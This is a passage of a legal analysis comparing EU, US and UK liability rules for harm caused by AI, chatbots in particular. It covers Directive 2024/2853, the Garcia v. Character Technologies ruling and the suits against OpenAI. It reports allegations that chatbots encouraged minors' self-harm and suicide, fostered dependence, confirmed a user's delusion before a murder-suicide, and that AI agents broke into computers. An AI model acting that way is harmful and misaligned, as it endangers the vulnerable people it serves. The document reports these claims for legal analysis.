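# EU AI liability rules compared with the United States and the United Kingdom

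## The European Union: strict liability for software, and the AI directive that was withdrawn

Civil liability law decides when one party must pay for harm that another has suffered. The injured person brings the claim by suing for money. Criminal law, by contrast, punishes offenders, and regulation sets rules in advance for public authorities to enforce. The old liability rules are hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system is software, often changes after it is sold, and is hard to inspect. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have responded differently, the EU with a new law on defective products that covers software from 9 December 2026.

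Anyone who brings a claim has to prove that they suffered damage, such as a burned hand or a ruined laptop, that the defendant's conduct or product fell below a legal standard, and that this shortfall caused the damage. Legal systems differ most over the standard. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care where they had a duty to take it. Lawyers in civil-law countries such as France and Germany call this fault liability. Strict liability doesn't require proof that the defendant was careless. If a kettle short-circuits and burns a customer, a negligence claim requires the customer to show that the manufacturer did something wrong, such as skipping a test that a careful company would run. The claim fails if the manufacturer tested properly but still sold one bad kettle. Under strict liability, however well the manufacturer tested, the customer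 has to show only that the kettle had a defect, meaning that it lacked the safety the law entitles people to expect, and that the defect caused the burn.

Product liability rules make producers pay for harm from defective products, and this liability is usually strict. The EU has had such rules since 1985, in Directive 85/374/EEC, and the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 comes from the same directive. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the 1985 rules.

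Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which can be the main difficulty when the product is software. An engineer can take a kettle apart to look for a defect, but someone harmed by a chatbot has only a transcript. It shows what the software produced, but not why, or whether the company's own tests had found the same behaviour. EU lawmakers described this problem in the recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, of the new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024). They noted that manufacturers know far more than their customers about how a product works (recital 42), and that a claimant might have to explain the inner workings of an AI system just to prove that it caused the harm (recital 48).

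An invented case illustrates how the three legal systems differ. A 17-year-old subscribes to a chatbot. Over several months it encourages him to harm himself, and he does, causing physical injuries. A doctor also diagnoses him with depression. During the same period, a software update deletes his personal photographs. His family has his conversations and medical records but cannot see how the company built the system.

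### The two proposals of September 2022

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two directives. A directive requires member states to pass national laws with a given content, which is called transposition. One would replace the 1985 rules on defective products. The other, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), dealt with claims based on fault. The Commission justified it partly on commercial grounds, citing a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as the most relevant external obstacle (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496*).

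The AI Liability Directive would have left each country's definition of fault unchanged. Article 1 limited it to rules on the disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof in fault-based claims outside contract (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*). Under Article 3, a court could have ordered a defendant to disclose evidence about a specific high-risk AI system that the claimant suspected of causing the damage. "High-risk" had the same meaning as in the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI systems. The Commission coupled this with a rebuttable presumption of non-compliance (EU Law Analysis, 2023), so a company that withheld its test records would have risked a finding that it had breached its duty, unless it could prove otherwise. Courts could have ordered disclosure only of necessary and proportionate evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. A general chatbot subscription might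 well have fallen outside the high-risk category, and the disclosure rule would then not have helped the family in the example.

Article 4 had a wider reach. Suppose the family sued under national fault law, arguing that the company had neglected a duty to test the chatbot's effect on minors. They would have to prove that the lack of testing led to the chatbot's messages and that the messages led to the injury. An outsider can hardly prove the first link, because that requires showing how the chatbot would have behaved if it had been properly tested. Article 4 would have allowed the court to presume this link between a breach of a duty of care and the system's output, as Hogan Lovells' *New presumption of causal link relating to AI systems* explains. The family would still have had to prove the breach and the link from the messages to the injury, and the company could have rebutted the presumption.

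The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and in October 2026 EU lawmakers were split over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The withdrawal mainly affects people whom product liability does not help. A company that loses money through a faulty AI system, or a job applicant whom an employer's software screens out unfairly, has to rely on national law, without EU rules to ease the burden of proof. So does someone whose complaint is about how a business used an AI system rather than how the manufacturer built it.

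### Directive 2024/2853: what it covers and who pays

The product liability proposal became Directive 2024/2853. Article 4(1) lists software as a product, which ends the old dispute over whether it is one. Under Recital 13, this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud on subscription, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, which excludes, for example, the content of media files and e-books, and mere source code.

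Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)). A company that builds the same code into a commercial product is still liable for its defects. Software supplied in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability (recital 14). It is less clear whether a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption. Januschewsky, who runs a small business and is about to release an app, doubts that it would but is not certain.

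Article 8 gives the injured person several possible defendants. The first is the manufacturer, which includes a business that puts its own name on someone else's product. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, and, if neither exists, the company that handles storage and dispatch. A distributor is liable only if it fails, within a month of a request, to identify its own supplier or one of these businesses in the EU. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market is liable for it as a manufacturer. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full sum from any of them (Article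 12).

Only natural persons can claim, so the directive does not cover a company's own losses. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A laptop used for both work and leisure is covered, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. Slightly oddly, the rule for data is stricter, and a folder of files with any professional use is excluded (recital 22). The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself, and pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim (recital 24). Januschewsky points out that the old rules' €500 deductible on property damage disappears.

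### Defect and proof

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts assess what the public at large may expect, using a list of circumstances, several of which concern software. One is the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Another is the time at which the product is judged. This is normally when it reached the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, it is when that control ends. The ability to send out updates is enough for control (Article 4(5)), so a cloud service may never leave the manufacturer's control. A better version or an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

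Under recital 31, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by warning of everything that might go wrong, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse by children.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The United States has a broader version of this, called discovery, but several EU countries have had little of it. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence clearly, which may mean compiling new documents.

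The claimant still bears the burden of proof (Article 10(1)), but the rest of Article 10 lightens it with presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

| Article | What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
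| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| 10(4) | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The last row matters most for AI. Many national courts require a high degree of probability before they treat a fact as proved, and Article 10(4) lowers that to "likely" in technically complex cases. The directive does not define "likely" with a figure. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of complexity. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty, and in an AI case need not explain which features of the system cause it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports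 that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market (Article 11(1)(c)). This defence is unavailable if the defect results from software within the manufacturer's control, including a faulty update or the lack of an update necessary for safety (Article 11(2)). The directive does not itself require manufacturers to supply updates (recital 51), but a manufacturer that stops supplying them is liable if the resulting defect harms someone.

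The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) protects a producer who proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company knew. Under recital 52, the relevant period is the whole time the product was within the manufacturer's control, so for an updatable product, discoveries made after its release also count.

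An injured person has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable business (Article 16). A separate long-stop bars claims ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years where a personal injury was slow to appear, regardless of when the injury was discovered (Article 17). A substantial modification, but not an ordinary update, starts a new ten-year period.

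### Twenty-seven national laws

Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, and many were on course to miss that deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm's count with under four months to go, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven more, including France, Ireland and Austria, were at an early stage and had not published a draft. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

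Germany has since also finished implementing the directive. Its parliament passed the new act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in late October and took comments until 12 November, but there was still no government bill on 4 December. The delay matters in practice because the directive is addressed to member states, and an injured person normally sues under the national statute that implements it.

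Article 3 forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than the directive's, except where the directive allows them a choice. They may choose whether to allow the development-risk defence, which Finland will continue to exclude, and compensation for pain and suffering also depends on national law. Finland and Sweden have gone further by dropping the word "excessive" from their drafts of the Article 10(4) test. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), who write for defence lawyers, expect this to encourage claimants to seek out a favourable court. Nothing in the directive expressly permits the change, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether it is allowed.

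Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force for products already on the market. The European Parliament and Council gave legal certainty as the reason (recital 63), so that manufacturers do not acquire new liabilities for products they released under the old law. The original wording applied the new rules to products placed on the market "after" 9 December and the old rules to those placed "before" that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction changed the date for the new rules to "after" 8 December.

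### The chatbot case under the new rules

Suppose the company launched its chatbot in January 2027, in a member state that has transposed the directive. The chatbot is software, and the subscription makes it commercial. The company's best opening argument is probably that the harm came from words, and that information is not a product. The family would answer that their complaint is about how an AI system behaved towards a user over months, not the content of a file, and recital 32 makes manufacturers answerable for behaviour. The family's reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it yet.

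If the company is American, the family can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If the company built the chatbot on another firm's defective model, the family can also sue that firm as the maker of a component.

The physical injuries are covered, and so is the depression, since a doctor has diagnosed it. The photographs count as private data. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), a Dutch news article, gives almost the same example of an app that empties a photo library, and says that until now the victim often received nothing. Compensation for the photographs may still be small. If the family can restore them from a free backup, there is no material loss. Otherwise, it can claim the cost of recovery. The pictures' sentimental value counts only where national law compensates that kind of loss.

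Proof is easier for the photographs than for the self-harm. An update that deletes a user's pictures is an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect, and it would presume causation because the loss is typical of that defect. For the self-harm, the transcripts and medical records should make the family's claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. The family could then ask for the company's safety tests, its records of similar complaints and an intelligible account of how it changed the system. If the company refused, the court would presume the defect. If it complied but the material was still too difficult to understand, the family would argue under Article 10(4) that a chatbot which encourages a minor to injure himself is likely to be defective, and that the encouragement is a likely cause of the self-harm. Causation would be the most contested issue, and the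 company would try to rebut any presumption of it, perhaps with evidence that the depression had begun before the subscription.

Terms of service that exclude liability have no effect against the family (Article 15). The company might argue that the boy was at fault, which can reduce or defeat the claim under Article 13(2). Blaming inattentive parents would help it less, because Article 13, as worded, treats them as third parties whose omissions do not reduce the boy's compensation. National law might still let the company seek a contribution from them afterwards. The development-risk defence looks weak, because the company would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the danger at any time while it controlled the software.

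If the chatbot had launched in 2025, the 1985 directive would apply. The correlation table annexed to the European Parliament and Council's new directive shows that the 1985 directive has no counterpart to the new rules on disclosure, presumptions or loss of data. The parties could also dispute whether software is a product. The family could rely on the new directive if they showed that the company had substantially modified the chatbot after 8 December 2026. Recital 40 treats modified software as reaching the market at the time of the change, and recital 39 treats it as a new product. Replacing the underlying model might qualify if it increased the danger and changed the product's performance in a way the original risk assessment had not foreseen. A routine update probably would not, even if it deleted all the boy's photographs.

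## The United States: lawsuits against chatbot makers, and state and federal bills

The United States has no national product liability statute comparable to the EU's directive. Its rules are mostly common law, which judges develop case by case and which varies by state. A federal court hearing a dispute between a Florida family and a California company also applies state law. A chatbot could therefore count as a product in Florida but not in California, unless legislators settle the matter.

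Court procedure matters as much as the liability rules. A jury usually decides the disputed facts and sets the damages, which can include punitive damages for especially bad conduct. In discovery, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. To reach discovery, a plaintiff needs only a plausible complaint, not the supporting evidence that Article 9 of the EU directive requires. Many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of the money they win. Hagens Berman, a law firm that is suing OpenAI, advertises that it charges nothing unless it wins. All this gives companies a strong reason to settle, and a settlement leaves the legal questions unanswered.

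### Two tests for a defective design

Plaintiffs usually challenge a chatbot's design or the lack of a warning, rather than claim that their copy was faulty, because every user gets much the same software. State courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective.

Under the consumer-expectations test, which resembles Article 7 of the EU directive, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well enough for a kettle, but ordinary consumers may have no settled idea of how safe a chatbot should be after months of intimate conversation.

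The other test weighs risks against benefits. The plaintiff must normally identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, such as a guard on a saw. The court then compares the harm that design would have prevented with its cost and its effect on the product's usefulness. A chatbot that ended every conversation about self-harm might protect some teenagers, but it would also cut off people looking for help.

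According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), it is also hard to show that a different design would have changed a chatbot's words, because developers cannot trace them to a particular piece of programming. Plaintiffs might avoid this problem by proposing a safeguard outside the model, such as a program that scans conversations and alerts a parent. An expert could run the program on the transcript to see whether it would have detected the danger.

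California, where plaintiffs have filed many of the suits against OpenAI, allows both tests, but it limits the consumer expectations test to products that ordinary users can judge from experience. Its version of the risk-benefit test is more favorable to plaintiffs. Since the state's Supreme Court decided *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, a plaintiff has had to show only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

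Plaintiffs usually add a negligence claim, which can proceed even if the court finds that the software is not a product. In the Los Angeles litigation over social media addiction, the court held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that Meta and other companies must stand trial, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025).

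### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using it at 14. According to her complaint, he talked mostly to *Game of Thrones* characters, in exchanges that became romantic and sexual, but also to one presented as a licensed therapist. He grew withdrawn and gave up basketball. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. Sewell killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

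In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). She was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, which argue that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

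Character Technologies argued that it supplied a service, not a product. Florida's law on strict liability gives examples of products, such as cars and chairs, without defining the term. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products, and families who blamed a violent video game for a killing have lost on that ground. Conway relied instead on a Florida trial court's decision that treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product, in a case where the plaintiff blamed the app's design for distracting a driver.

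Garcia had also complained about the app's design, alleging that the app did not verify users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway let the product claims proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction is easier to apply to a missing age check than to human mannerisms, which a chatbot can show only through words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

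The defendants also argued that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared it with video games and social media, which are protected, but had not explained how words strung together by a language model are similar. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to such a model. If a higher court treats chatbot output as fully protected speech, many of these suits could fail.

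The company argued that it owed Sewell no duty of care, as the negligence claim required. Conway found no authority for treating it like a hospital with a patient in its custody. But Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk, and Garcia's allegations about the app's release met that test. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger. Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, which then supplied the specialised computing the app needed. If true, that could make Google liable as the maker of a component, or for aiding and abetting. Conway rejected only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

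No appeal court reviewed the ruling. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Dawn reported that the settlement was "in principle" and still needed to be finalised and approved by the court. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had settled four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Other courts can follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to, and lawyers disagree about how much it resolved. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open, although Conway answered it for the claims about the app's design.

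### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI from four California counties, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination places separate suits before one judge to avoid conflicting rulings on the same question. OpenAI supported it, but two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a coordination judge took over.

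The original petition covered eight of the twelve cases. Five were wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Four of those families also allege that OpenAI broke the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and that this breach is itself negligence. The petitioners say ChatGPT makes users psychologically dependent by storing intimate details in its memory, imitating human empathy, and tending to agree with whatever the user feels. They also say OpenAI did too little safety testing and gave no adequate warning.

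Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his family sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The allegation is shrewd under the risk-benefit test because a company can't easily call an alternative design unworkable if it uses that design elsewhere.

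OpenAI's main defence in that case is causation. In November 2025 it argued that Adam had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Earlier suicidal thoughts do not automatically defeat the claim, because under California law the product need only have been a substantial factor in the harm, not its sole cause. The repeated prompts to seek help are evidence of a safeguard, but they could also help the plaintiffs, since a jury might ask why a system that recognised the danger so often did not end the conversation.

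The company also pleaded misuse, citing its terms, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. Misuse is a weaker defence if the company could foresee it, and teenagers' use of ChatGPT was easy to foresee.

According to National Law Review, OpenAI describes ChatGPT in the coordinated cases as "a software-based service", which would take it outside strict product liability. In a separate suit, a father blames Google's chatbot for his son's suicide. Google similarly argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Plaintiffs reply, as Garcia did, that they are suing over the chatbots' design.

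They give a similar answer on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which OpenAI raised in its response to the Raines. This federal law protects online services from liability for publishing what other people write. Social media companies have used it successfully, but it fits chatbots poorly because their replies come from the company's own model.

OpenAI's argument that it had no duty is strongest when a user hurts someone else. A woman claims ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

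*Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. The administrator of his estate alleges that the chatbot confirmed his delusion that his mother was plotting against him. First County Bank represents Adams's estate in one of the coordinated cases, and OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the two suits overlapped. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that a design that encourages self-harm does not necessarily encourage violence towards others, and that OpenAI may have known of one risk without knowing of the other. Seeborg did not consider whether the claims were sound, although Hagens Berman, which brought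 the case, lists the ruling as a denied motion to dismiss.

As of early December 2026, no trial date or ruling on the merits appears to have been reported in *Lyons* or the coordinated cases. The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases.

### The attorneys general and a bankruptcy

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but largely identical suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they cite incidents of AI agents breaking into computers. Consumer protection law generally lets a state seek penalties,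 or an order to change a product, without proving that the product injured a particular person. The penalties do not usually go to injured people, but evidence from these suits could help private plaintiffs.

That same month Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property.

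A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims must submit them in the bankruptcy, where they normally rank behind lenders with security over the company's assets. A court can also let a buyer take the business free of old claims. Anyone still owed settlement money would probably have to compete with other creditors. Character.AI may turn out to be judgment-proof (unable to pay court-awarded damages) unless it has insurance that covers them. The halt does not usually protect other defendants, so a new claimant would have good reason to sue Google as well. Conway's view that Google may be a component maker would then matter a great deal, though it has never been tested at trial.

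### Bills that widen, limit or displace liability

The AI LEAD Act would reduce some of this uncertainty by creating a federal right to sue. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let claimants sue a developer on four grounds: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer (a business that uses someone else's system) would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The Act would pre-empt (override) only state laws that conflict with it, so states could provide stronger protections. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and neither chamber had voted on it by the start of 2026.

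California has already passed two narrower laws, both in force since January 2026. AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including causation and the fault of others. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

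A Rhode Island bill of 2025, S 358, went further by proposing strict liability without proof of a defect. Developers would be liable if their model injured someone through conduct that would count as negligence or another civil wrong if a person did it. The bill would protect only people who were not using the model, and it would make an exception where the user intended or could have foreseen the harm.

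Other proposals offer developers protection in return for safety work. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given them a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would not affect a suit like the Raines', because it is aimed at catastrophes such as mass deaths.

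Congress could also displace state AI laws without passing similar federal ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so ordinary product liability would probably have survived, but AB 316 would have been at risk. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, but in December 2025 President Trump used one to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to ask for a bill to pre-empt them.

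### The chatbot case under US law

If the 17-year-old lived in California, it would not matter whether the chatbot launched in 2025 or 2027, because US law has no equivalent of the directive's cut-off date. He would generally have until his twentieth birthday to sue over his injuries, because the two-year limit starts when he turns 18.

His lawyers would sue over the self-harm and depression, claiming strict liability for the chatbot's design and missing warnings. They would also claim negligence, in case the judge decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. They would focus on features such as the chatbot's memory and its lack of protection for minors, and say as little as possible about the opinions it expressed. If the court followed Conway, the suit would survive a motion to dismiss. His lawyers could then obtain the company's records, including staff emails, through discovery.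 If the company destroyed or withheld evidence, the judge could impose penalties, including telling the jury that it may assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company.

The boy would not have the EU's presumptions of defect and causation. He would need to show that the design was more likely than not a substantial factor in his injuries, which is a lower standard than many European courts apply. Under *Barker*, the company would then have to justify the design. As in the EU, it would probably point to any earlier depression. It would probably also argue that his decision to harm himself broke the chain of causation, as courts have traditionally held, with exceptions. AB 316 would prevent it from blaming the software's autonomy. SB 243 might give him a further claim if the product counts as a companion chatbot and the company broke one of the law's specific rules.

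A jury could compensate him for pain and suffering, and add punitive damages if it found that managers had knowingly ignored the danger. His damages would fall if the jury found him partly at fault.

The family's claim for the lost photographs would be much weaker than in the EU. Strict liability covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and courts have not settled whether digital files count as property for this purpose. The family could sue for breach of contract instead, but the terms of service probably cap what the company owes. The boy, as a minor, could probably cancel the contract, as Garcia sought to do on Sewell's behalf, but he could hardly then sue for breach of it. Few lawyers would take such a small claim for a share of the proceeds. If the update wiped many customers' pictures, they could try to bring a class action, unless the terms require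 private arbitration for every dispute.

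## The United Kingdom: the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and its proposed reform

Great Britain still applies the product liability rules that the EU is replacing. Parliament put the 1985 directive into effect through Part 1 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, and the UK had left the EU by the time the European Commission proposed a successor. The Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, now proposes changes that would bring British law close to the EU's again. Until Parliament acts on them, a person injured by a chatbot in Britain will probably have to prove that the company was careless.

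### What the Act covers

Section 1 defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including a component of another product. The producer is normally the manufacturer. Under section 2, a business that presents itself as the producer by putting its name on the product is equally liable, as is one that imports the product into the UK to sell it. A shop is liable only if the injured person asks it who made or imported the product and it fails to name one of these businesses or its own supplier within a reasonable time. Section 2 has no special rule for online marketplaces, which did not exist in 1987.

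A product is defective under section 3 if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers all the circumstances, including the marketing, any warnings, the uses that the producer could reasonably expect, and the time when the producer supplied the product. The time of supply is easier to apply to products that stay the same after supply than to chatbots, which their producers may change every few weeks.

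Section 5 covers death, personal injury and damage to property of a kind ordinarily intended for private use, provided the owner mainly uses it that way. A court cannot award damages for property damage of £275 or less, or for damage to the defective product itself. Claimants must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. A long-stop bars the claim ten years after the producer supplied the product.

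The development-risk defence in section 4 applies if, given the state of knowledge at the time, a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission thought this wording too lenient on producers, because it seemed to depend on what a reasonable manufacturer would have known rather than what anyone could have known. The Commission took the UK to the European Court of Justice and lost in 1997. The court saw no evidence that British judges would read the section more favourably to producers than the directive allowed.

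### Whether software is "goods"

Lawyers usually take "goods" to mean things a person can touch. The Act covers software built into such things, as the legal directory Legal 500 notes. A toy with a built-in chatbot is therefore a product, but the same chatbot on a website may not be.

The two main cases on software come from outside product liability law. In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), a faulty program had led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The Court of Appeal held the supplier liable for breach of contract. Sir Iain Glidewell, one of the judges, added that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program alone is not. The supplier's employee had installed the program and taken the disk away, so on this view the council had received no goods. The decision did not depend on this remark, so later courts do not have to follow the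 remark.

In *Computer Associates v Software Incubator*, a sales agent whose contract had ended could claim compensation only if the software it promoted counted as goods. The Court of Appeal decided in 2018 that downloaded software did not. The Supreme Court referred the question to the European Court of Justice, which held in 2021 that downloaded software was goods if the customer had paid for a permanent licence. This helps a claimant under the 1987 Act only a little, because the court was interpreting a directive on commercial agents. A chatbot subscriber also has no permanent licence, and usually no copy of the model.

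The most recent guidance is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, to cover harm that nobody intended. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the UKJT thinks pure software and most chatbots are unlikely to be goods. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have often cited the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

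### Blood and hips

Claimants have struggled under the Act even when they were clearly suing over a product. In their best-known victory, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the claimants had been infected with hepatitis C through transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to tell which. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, even if the authority could not have avoided the infections. The development-risk defence failed because the risk was known. The same reasoning would help people harmed by AI, because developers know that language models sometimes produce dangerous replies, even if they cannot predict which ones.

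Later judges have been less generous to claimants. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the steel stem of a man's artificial hip broke about three years after surgery. Mr Justice Hickinbottom disagreed with Burton about avoidability. He held that a court could consider a product's benefits, whether a safer design was feasible, and whether the product met regulatory standards. He found no defect, because any design for an artificial hip involves a compromise between strength and other qualities.

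In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), more than 300 people claimed that metal debris from their artificial hips had damaged the surrounding tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews held that shedding debris was not a defect in itself, because all such hips do it. The claimants had to show that this model was materially more likely to fail than the alternatives, and their statistics did not establish that.

*Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a Scottish case about another metal hip, was the first claim under the Act to reach the Supreme Court, according to Lexology's *Product Liability 2025* (2025). Mr Hastings relied on surgeons' concerns, official safety notices and the manufacturer's withdrawal of the product. The court held that these did not prove a defect when the reliable statistics did not show an abnormal failure rate.

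A court would probably compare a chatbot with the hip implants rather than the infected blood, because the complaint is about its design. The claimant might then need to show that the chatbot was more dangerous than other chatbots. The hip claimants could use a national register of joint replacements, but there is no comparable register of injuries from chatbots.

### Suing in negligence

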